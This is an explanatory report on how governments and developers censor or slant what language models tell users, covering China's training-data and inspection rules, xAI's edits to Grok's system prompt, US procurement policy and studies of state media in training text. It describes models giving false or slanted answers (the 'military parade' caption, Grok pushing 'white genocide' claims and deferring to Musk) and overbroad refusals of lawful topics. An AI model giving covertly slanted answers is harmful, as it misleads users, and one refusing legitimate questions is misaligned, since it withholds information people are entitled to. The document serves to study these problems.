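# Censorship and Manipulation: Two Ways a Powerful Actor Can Control What AI Models Tell People

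## Two ways to control what a model tells people

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models with a chat window, and hundreds of millions of people use them, many to look things up. A government or company that decides how a widely used model answers therefore has some control over what those people learn. It can make the model withhold information (censorship) or distort facts and slant its answers (manipulation). This pairing comes from *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper for other AI researchers about the misuse of their methods.

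On 5 June 1989, after the Chinese army had crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing hundreds of people or more, a man stood in front of a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue and stopped it. Suppose a student uploads the photograph of him, known as Tank Man, to a chatbot and asks what it shows. One model replies that it cannot discuss this topic. A second describes the man and the tanks, gives the date and explains what the army had just done. A third answers, as fluently as the second, that the picture shows a military parade. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar answer from a real model that answers questions about images, which described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade" conveying "grandeur and national pride".

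The student learns nothing about 1989 from the refusal, but does learn that this model will not talk about it. Yang and colleagues call a refusal "an honest signal" because it marks the edge of what the system will say, and the student can then rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The full answer gives a date and a place that the student can check. The parade answer leaves the student worse off than the refusal would, with a false belief and no obvious reason to keep looking.

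### How a model comes to answer as it does

Given some text, a language model predicts which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines these predictions. Ball and Hackemann divide a developer's control over the result into three stages.

In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Most of what it can say about 1989 comes from this text. Before training, developers filter out duplicates, personal details and adult sites, sometimes with crude rules, such as counting the dirty words on a page, and sometimes with another model that judges quality. A fact missing from the filtered text will not appear in the model's answers unless someone supplies it in later training or in the conversation.

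Post-training shapes how the model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widespread method, people say which answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the main model until its answers score well with the second. Other methods replace much of the human judging with written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own drafts against a list of principles, and in OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, it learns to reason through a set of policies before it replies. All this work to make a model behave as its makers intend is usually called alignment.

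In the third stage, when the model is in use, the developer usually places a system prompt before the user's question. This is a set of standing instructions that the user normally cannot see. Separate filters may also check the question or the finished answer and block it. A developer can rewrite a system prompt immediately and at almost no cost, but the effect is shallow because the model's parameters don't change. Changes to the pre-training text have the deepest effect and cost the most.

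### The two definitions

Ball and Hackemann base their definitions of censorship and manipulation on the Cambridge Dictionary. Censorship is a system in which an authority limits the ideas people may express and keeps communications from the public because of the ideas in them. In AI, this means making specific information inaccessible to a model's users. Manipulation is influencing or controlling someone "to your advantage, often without anyone knowing it". Whoever controls a model can do this by steering it to distort facts or give biased answers. Ball and Hackemann consider manipulation the subtler danger and warn that its systematic use could shift opinions on a mass scale.

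Censorship depends on whether a person who asks for a piece of information can get it, while manipulation depends on how a person's beliefs about the world change and who benefits. A single answer can therefore both censor and manipulate, as the parade answer does by hiding the killings and putting something false in their place.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Censorship and manipulation overlap most when a model leaves information out. For example, a model might write a biography of Joseph Stalin that doesn't mention the accusations of genocide against him. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) classifies this example as censorship. The study, which examines how 14 models describe political figures, distinguishes "hard" censorship, a refusal or an error message, from "soft" censorship, an answer with notable elements missing. *Information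 Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, also counts missing key terms and evasive replies as censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) accepts the label "soft censorship" for omission through selective framing, but measures only explicit refusals. The label is imperfect because Noels and colleagues describe soft censorship as making an answer "incomplete or slanted", and a slanted answer is partly manipulative.

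Omission is too common to simply reclassify as manipulation, though. Yang and colleagues had AI models score 21,708 answers against lists of facts that a faithful answer would contain. They found that 84.7% of the answers fell short, mostly through harmless omission, while 10.9% advanced the government's official account. Part of the gap comes from the task, since many prompts asked only for a description of what was visible. But every answer leaves out nearly everything. The important questions are whether the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion and whether the omissions consistently favor one side. A biography of Stalin can leave out his height without misleading readers, but leaving out the terror would mislead them even if every sentence were true. Omission is best treated as a separate category on the border between censorship and manipulation.

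Safety refusals also complicate the definition of censorship. A model that will not explain how to build a bomb fits the definition quite well, because the information exists, someone wants it, and the developer has blocked access to it. Ball and Hackemann accept this and point out that the technique that blocks bomb instructions can block a historical fact with no technical change. Yadav and colleagues instead count a refusal as censorship only if it stems from political sensitivity, so they need a way to tell political refusals from safety refusals. They took 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, extracted the topics, and asked each model only whether it could answer questions about those topics. Answering yes harms nobody, so they counted a refusal at this point as censorship. The test is imperfect, since a model might also decline because it knows little about the topic. They also report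 that Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused questions that are sensitive in China but answered questions about France, which is a simpler sign of censorship.

Some refusals are about legal liability rather than safety or politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a model that refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, because the allegations could be defamatory. Legal scholars call it "collateral censorship" when an intermediary suppresses lawful speech to avoid liability. Perhaps nobody at the company wanted to keep the subject from the public, but the user still does not get the page.

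A model can also persuade honestly. If it argues openly for a carbon tax and gives its reasons along with the costs, it may change someone's mind, but few people would call that manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often works covertly and bypasses that evaluation. In an influential 2019 account, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they say it affects people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of. By this account, the parade answer is manipulation because its influence is hidden, while the refusal and the carbon-tax argument are not, because both are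 in plain view.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation often happens in the open. One of his examples is a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be. She cancels the trip, even though she may see exactly what he is doing. Klenk's deeper objection is that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether someone had manipulated a target would depend on how alert the target was. In the photograph example, the model's sentence about a parade would manipulate the student but not a historian of modern China reading over the student's shoulder. That seems wrong, because whatever the developer did to the model, it did once, before either reader saw the sentence.

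Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. By this definition, a developer that trains a model to repeat a party line, without caring whether the answers give users any grounds for believing it, is manipulating them even if every user sees through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival accounts and notes that some writers doubt any definition will work. For AI models, the dictionary's "often" looks about right. Manipulation is usually hidden, and is more dangerous when it is, but it does not have to be.

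The last difficulty is unintended slant, which a model can pick up from the text it learned from. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) examines four things that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and concludes that nobody can yet rule out systems that learn to manipulate without their designers' intent. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) also notes that covert influence need not come from deliberate misuse. One can count unintended slant as manipulation by dropping the requirement of intent, or keep the requirement and conclude that it isn't manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds some middle positions, including the view that a system manipulates when its designer took too little care to prevent it.

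The dictionary definition of manipulation suggests intent, since influence "to your advantage" presupposes somebody whose advantage it is. The word "slant" avoids the dispute over intent because it describes a consistent lean whatever the cause. Manipulation is the narrower charge that a controlling actor put the slant there. A developer that discovers an accidental slant, finds that it suits, and leaves it alone is a hard case, though on the carelessness view this probably counts as manipulation. In practice, two models can give identical answers, one by design and the other by accident, and nobody could tell from the answers which was which. Noels and colleagues say that the intent behind censorship is often impossible to assess, so they use the word "censorship" without requiring intent.

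### Why alignment methods serve both purposes

Beyond these definitions, Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are dual-use, like nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and bombs. They cite a definition on which alignment makes AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values", but the definition doesn't specify whose. The predictor in reinforcement learning from human feedback learns whatever preferences its human judges express, so a developer can get a model that favors its views by recruiting judges who share them. Written principles work the same way whether they forbid hate speech or criticism of a head of state. A filter that catches bomb recipes will catch mentions of Tiananmen if someone trains it on different examples. Every improvement in these methods therefore also helps anyone who wants to control information, and Ball and Hackemann cite cases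 in China and at Elon Musk's company xAI where they believe the misuse has already begun.

Ball and Hackemann consider objections from two sides. Some people will say that the danger is overstated, because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done, and because democracies have courts and laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, that guard against abuse. Ball and Hackemann reply that such laws need a state that is willing and able to enforce them, even on foreign models, and that many countries have no such laws. Governments can ban foreign models, but a ban is public and does not let a government slant a model's answers.

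Others will say that the danger is great enough to stop alignment research. The libertarian version of this argument is that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for harmful content, and that adults can decide for themselves what to read. On this view, jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, are a kind of insurance for freedom. Ball and Hackemann disagree that alignment research should stop, because models without safeguards would make crime and terrorism easier and because the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision.

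The technical premise of the dual-use argument is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much research adds to the danger, since the simplest tool, the system prompt, requires almost no expertise. But crude steering tends to be noticed. When xAI's model Grok was told to be more "politically incorrect", it also produced antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler, and the press reported it. A developer with finer control might have shifted the model's politics and nothing else. If so, better alignment methods matter more for manipulation, which needs precision, than for censorship, where a list of banned words is often enough.

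### When control counts as misuse

All alignment suppresses or alters some output, so that alone can't make a use of it misuse. Ball and Hackemann count a use of alignment as misuse if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information, as set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The second is that it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who can neither see the decisions nor do anything about them. They intend these criteria to identify only the clear cases. Societies differ over where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, and they acknowledge that a researcher's own background will affect any judgement on that question.

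There is more room for dispute than that example suggests. Article 29 of the Declaration allows the law to limit rights for the sake of morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. Governments that censor usually say they are setting limits of this kind, and Ball and Hackemann note that a state could stretch the legal meaning of "harmful content" to cover more uses, possibly on the pretext of national security. So the first criterion doesn't settle the usual dispute, which is over whether a given limit is justified. The criterion is also hard to apply to companies, because they have not committed themselves to the Declaration as states have. In the United States, the First Amendment might even protect a company that slants its own model.

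The second criterion has the opposite fault of being too broad. Refusing to repeat the Wikipedia page protects the company from a lawsuit but disadvantages users, who have no say in it. Read literally, the criterion makes this misuse, though it looks more like ordinary corporate caution. The part about visibility is also odd, because a developer could partly escape the criterion by publishing its system prompt, without making its answers any less slanted.

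Well-meant distortion is even harder to judge. A health ministry might have a chatbot overstate the safety of a vaccine so that more people take it. Nobody profits privately, so the second criterion does not apply. The first might, since users have lost access to accurate information, but the ministry would answer that it acted for the general welfare. Philosophers are similarly divided over manipulation for the target's own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can sometimes defeat or outweigh. Two reasonable people could read the same chatbot answer and disagree about how many lives saved would be enough to outweigh that presumption.

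## How governments and developers control a model's answers

A developer holds the training text, the parameters and the servers, so it can change a model's answers directly. Governments mostly work through developers, using laws, inspections and contracts. Both can intervene in pre-training, post-training or the running service. Ball and Hackemann rate intervention at each point for the resources it takes and the depth of the change, and the first five rows below show their ratings. The last row depends on whether a method can only remove answers or can also supply new ones.

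| | Filtering training text | Post-training | Running service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | pre-training pipeline | model parameters | the live service |
| Computing cost | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |
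| Best suited to | censorship | both | system prompts: both; filters: censorship |

### Filtering the training text

Only someone who runs the whole pre-training pipeline can filter the training data, and changing the filter later means training the model again. A list of keywords or banned websites is enough to remove a named event from the data. Removing a viewpoint is harder because people can express it in many ways, so the developer needs a classifier, a second model that recognises it. Ball and Hackemann expect such classifiers to get easier to build as language models improve.

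Filtering training data works better for censorship than for manipulation, because no jailbreak can extract facts that the model never learned. A developer could also slant a model's answers by filtering out one side of an argument, but the effect is hard to control because the developer has to guess what the model will learn from the remaining text.

China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, requires developers to sample each source of text before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they must reject the whole source. The category covers pornography and terrorism, but also anything that harms the image of the state, so developers might have to exclude a foreign newspaper's football reports because of its China coverage. Developers must then check at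 least 4,000 items of the training text by hand and find 96% of them clean. According to Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*, engineers told the Financial Times that these rules are awkward to meet because most models learn from English-language data. A government can also add its own text, and state media in the training data can affect models far outside that government's jurisdiction.

### Post-training on preferences or principles

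Post-training requires the model's parameters and some computing power, though much less than pre-training. The developer has both, and anyone who downloads a model with published parameters may too, but these users rarely reach as many people. Changes made in post-training affect every conversation. They are shallower than changes to the pre-training text because the model still retains what it learned earlier, which further training or a jailbreak can sometimes recover.

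This point of control works equally well for censorship and manipulation. To censor, a developer collects questions the model should refuse and trains it to refuse them. To manipulate, the developer picks sympathetic human judges or rewrites the principles. Rewriting the principles is quicker because it doesn't require recruiting new judges or collecting new preferences.

The Chinese state helps determine who labels the data used to train models. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that followed the TC260 document, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires developers to train data labellers, test them on subjects that include the relevant laws, and use only those who pass. A reviewer must also approve every label that concerns safety. "Safety" here includes political content, and people who have passed a test on what the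 law forbids will probably label accordingly. The requirements are not sinister in themselves, since any careful company trains its labellers.

A developer can also change its approach between versions. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compares DeepSeek's original R1 model with an update, R1-0528. The original tended to withhold certain facts or avoid sensitive terms, while the update gave ready-made Party positions, such as that Tibet is "an inalienable part of China". New post-training is the most likely cause, though the answers alone don't prove it.

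### Controls on the running service

A system prompt can tell the model to avoid a subject, which is censorship, or to push a claim, which is manipulation. But everything the model has already learned also affects its answers, so the results can be erratic.

Filters on questions and answers give less control. They can block a reply but can't rewrite it, so they are mainly tools of censorship. Users occasionally see this happen. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. The model evidently hadn't learned to refuse that question, and a separate filter presumably blocked the finished answer.

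Under the Chinese standards, developers should keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms and update it every week. TC260 also told services to take measures such as suspending users who enter prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each service set its own limit on violations if it announces the rule. It also covers models that run on a phone or laptop, whose answers never pass through the developer's servers. These models must check their own output with tools such as a keyword library, update the library when the device is online, and keep logs.

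### China: rules, thresholds and inspections

*China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) describes a system in which the Chinese state tries to control what goes into a model and then checks the model before its release. The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. A developer that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report the matter. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service,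 and to prosecution if a crime is involved.

The final rules are milder than the draft. In April 2023 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), proposed requiring developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls this standard effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected publicly, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The version published that July requires only "effective measures" to improve those qualities in the training data. It also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and products for foreign users are exempt.

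The thresholds are in the technical standards. A developer builds three banks of questions and tests the model on samples from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| General test questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | at least 90% of answers free of those risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | at most 5% refused |

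The cap on refusals in the last row applies only to the bank of acceptable questions. That bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse every question about China. A Financial Times article, quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* (2024), describes the cap more broadly, reporting that models should not reject more than 5% of the questions put to them.

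This probably pushes developers from censorship towards manipulation. The model has to answer most questions about Chinese history, and its answers must not harm the nation's image. An accurate answer about Ming dynasty porcelain meets both requirements, but an accurate answer about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward might not, so the safest answer leaves out the causes or repeats the official account. Neither standard orders developers to distort anything, but penalising both silence and criticism gives them an incentive to do so.

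It is less clear how binding the thresholds are. The 2024 document stated the refusal rates as requirements. The 2025 standard puts them in an appendix marked "for Reference", while its main text keeps the 90% figure and a general duty to refuse extreme questions and answer the rest. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

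The regulator has reportedly asked companies for at least ten times the minimum numbers of questions in the written standard. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test the model and submit 5,000 to 10,000 that it will decline. About half of the questions it will decline concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the process.

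The inspections are demanding, and their standards are unclear. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a special CAC team "sat in our conference room to do the audit". The company failed the first time without learning exactly why, asked its competitors for advice, and passed the second time after "a bit of guessing and adjusting". The process took months. A company that doesn't know which answers will fail has good reason to refuse more questions than necessary, and Language Log mentions that some developers reject every question about Xi.

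The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment takes the faster approvals as a sign that Beijing is confident it can control what chatbots say, although the number would also rise if more companies applied. The Endowment suggests that another reason for some easing is that a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a stray remark about Tiananmen threatens the Party much less than a post that millions share.

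Enforcement continues after approval. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) quotes the CAC's account of a campaign that ran from April to July 2025. According to the CAC, the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources", and two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a later campaign had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content by September 2026, and that the developers of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training text and output. Xinhua lists the campaign's targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The total is therefore weak evidence about the extent of political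 censorship, though "false information" could include political content.

Regulation is the most plausible explanation for why Chinese models refuse to answer political questions, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Pan and Xu compare models from inside and outside China and explicitly make no causal claim. They do find that ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in their sample based on a version released before the Measures took effect, refused far less often than the others. One model is limited evidence, but the published requirements and the accounts of inspections support the same explanation.

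### xAI: a developer adjusts its own model

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on Musk's social network X. It is the best-documented case of a developer changing a model's politics without any government telling it to. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* (2025) describes how users discovered in February 2025 that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to avoid sources that named Musk or Donald Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation. This was censorship that protected the company's owner. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025) records that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who, it said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

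On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began posting about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. This time the instruction supplied a claim instead of hiding one. In a statement quoted by IT-Online (2025), xAI called the change unauthorised and said it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policies. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, require a review before employees could alter them, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) notes that whoever made the edit got around an existing review process. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust that month. xAI did not say whether the same edit was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

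Other changes were open. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning" (WUSF, 2025). Grok then named low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI also instructed Grok in July 2025 to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The instruction to be "politically incorrect", which had antisemitic results, dates from the same period.

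The New York Times measured the combined effect of xAI's prompt changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, 2025). The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Comparing the prompts helps separate their effect from that of other changes to the model. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, contrary to what Musk wanted, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

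Another episode that July showed the limits of publishing prompts. X users noticed that when asked political questions, the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts and then agreed with them, even though nobody had asked for his opinion. According to *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* (2025), developers who confirmed the pattern suspected that post-training or hidden instructions caused it. xAI apparently removed the behaviour by updating the published prompt. A system prompt can therefore correct behaviour it did not cause, and reading the prompt beforehand would not necessarily have revealed that behaviour.

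Users caught these changes to Grok because its answers were odd or because they obtained the prompt. A small, well-made change in post-training would be detectable in neither way, so the Grok cases are a poor guide to how often developers interfere. Nobody knows how many such changes xAI or other developers have made.

### US procurement rules on "woke AI"

A government can refuse to buy a model even when it can't order the developer to change it. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles: they must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and they must be ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts for those judgements or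 can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance for agencies on putting the principles into contracts.

As written, the neutrality principle is close to a rule against manipulation, and it would condemn a hidden instruction like the one users found in Grok in February 2025. But the order's idea of bias covers contested concepts as well as factual errors. Its only named example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include the distortion of facts about race or sex, but also concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Distorting facts is inaccurate under any politics. Scholars and voters disagree about systemic racism, however, and a model that sets out the evidence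 for it could look biased to one official and accurate to the next, so a vendor with a large contract at stake may decide to have its model say less about the subject.

Ball and Hackemann cite the Trump administration's demands, including the removal of instructions about diversity, as political pressure on developers in a democracy. The defence is that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys, and the order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately. That is a real difference from China, where a service that fails the assessment can't lawfully open to the public. The difference is smaller if developers sell the same model to everybody, because the government's preferences then reach private users too.

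### Could governments simply ban models instead?

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, Pan and Xu note, and it has also blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Article 20 of the Interim Measures provides for technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. A ban makes control over the remaining models more valuable because it removes their competitors. People who can't use a foreign chatbot will use a domestic one, and the government then has to decide what that one may tell them. All the standards and inspections described above came after the ChatGPT ban.

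A government can also influence foreign developers by threatening to ban them. Ball and Hackemann point out that access to the Chinese market depends on accepting Chinese censorship, and that Google once censored its search results there. They worry that AI developers will apply the strictest country's rules to all users because a separate version for each country costs too much. This is possible, but they cite no AI company that has done it. Their own ratings also weaken the argument, because adding a system prompt or a filter for one country is cheap. The worry is more serious for training text and post-training, where separate versions are expensive.

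### Does the law in democracies prevent abuse?

The EU's AI Act is narrower than Ball and Hackemann's description of European law as explicitly outlawing practices that could manipulate public opinion. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The student who wrongly believes that Tank Man was watching a parade has made no decision and suffered no harm that a court could easily measure. A long campaign to slant answers before an election would make a stronger case, though someone would have to prove that it had changed what people did.

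The Act's disclosure rules may be more useful, since developers must give the authorities information about their training methods and data. An inspector with those documents could find a refusal dataset or a biased set of principles that users would never see. This helps against a developer acting alone, but not if the authority receiving the documents asked for the slant.

American law mostly restrains the government rather than developers. The First Amendment would probably stop the government from ordering developers to censor their models or promote an official view. It might also protect a developer that slants its own model, although courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it was. The government has more freedom when it buys models than when it regulates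 them.

For now, a developer in xAI's position risks embarrassment more than legal action, except possibly under consumer law. Musk has promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and a regulator could argue that secretly telling it to ignore unflattering sources made that claim deceptive.

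## Influence through the text that models learn from

Rules, inspections and contracts work only if a government has some hold over the developer. But a government can also affect models that it neither owns nor regulates, because developers train them on text from the web and governments shape a good deal of that text. Censorship removes some of it, since nobody can copy a critical post into a training set once a Chinese platform has deleted it. Governments also add text through coordinated media, as when many newspapers print the same official script. As a result, the official account appears often in a model's training data and other accounts appear rarely, even if the developer is in California and has never dealt with a Chinese official.

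Much of the text that models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) searched the archive for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. State media are also easy to collect because they are often free to read. Many independent newspapers have paywalls, and some, such as the New York Times, are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment.

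### From official script to chatbot answer

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six linked studies published in Nature, is the fullest attempt to trace this influence. The researchers began with two collections of Chinese text that they call "state-coordinated media": 530,694 articles that newspapers printed from official scripts on the central government's orders, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

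They compared these articles with the about 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with an article that human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The share was higher, between 3% and 24%, among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

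Waight and colleagues point out that the 3.1 million matching documents are about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, since it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in a similar way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that excluded every such site would fail to remove most of the official text copied across the web.

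OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the companies' models had memorised. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Five commercial models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had very probably seen these phrases in training, but memorising a phrase need not make a model's answers more favourable to the people who wrote it.

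Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training a model on more of it. They used Llama 2 13b, a small model from Meta with published parameters, whose training data had included very little Chinese. They continued its pre-training on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. Each version then got the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and judged which answer was more favourable. If the extra text had made no difference, each version would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

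After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three sets of documents made its answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, and was strongest in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the training text.

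This experiment is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because Waight and colleagues chose the text and held the rest of the training fixed. It shows that official text can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how far such text has shifted ChatGPT's. The scripted articles were the last Chinese text that Llama 2 learned from, and models tend to retain best what they learned last. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are scattered among trillions of other words, and post-training may then strengthen or weaken their effect.

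### The same question in two languages

A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. If official text has influenced commercial models, they should therefore describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each was written in. Nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on its subject. For questions about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time, compared with a near-chance 52.8% for other questions.

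When a judge model replaced the assistants, the gap appeared in all four models tested and was wider in the larger ones. Claude Opus's answers were more favourable to China in Chinese in 88.2% of the comparisons, and the smaller Claude Sonnet's in 68.8%. Several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not consistently more favourable to Britain or the United States. The results were similar for questions that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the political requests in the ChatGPT sample asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, so other people probably read some of these answers.

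The comparison shows that the language of the question changes the answer, but it can't show why. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, even without the Publicity Department's influence, and developers may do less post-training in Chinese. In the Llama experiment, even random Chinese web pages made the model somewhat more favourable, so ordinary Chinese text probably accounts for part of the gap, although that text has also been censored. English isn't a neutral baseline either, so an answer can be more favourable to Beijing than the English one and also more accurate.

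Ahmed and colleagues kept the language fixed and varied the script. Mainland China writes in simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. In both scripts, they asked seven Western models to "tell me about" more than a thousand subjects that are sensitive in China, including censored keywords and the names of 500 political prisoners. They used 491 ordinary nouns as a control. In one example, when asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT wrote mostly about music, farming and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

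The overall results are more mixed than that example. Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of "censorship bias" in every model, but few models showed it on all four of their measures. The researchers trained a classifier to tell censored from uncensored Chinese text, using a mainland encyclopedia and Chinese Wikipedia. It rated answers in simplified characters as more like censored text for four of the seven models, but less like it for the two Claude models. The models also refused more often in traditional characters, which mainland censorship wouldn't predict, but the researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence. Some of the ordinary nouns also produced differences. The best-supported finding is probably that most models gave blander, less opinionated answers in simplified characters.

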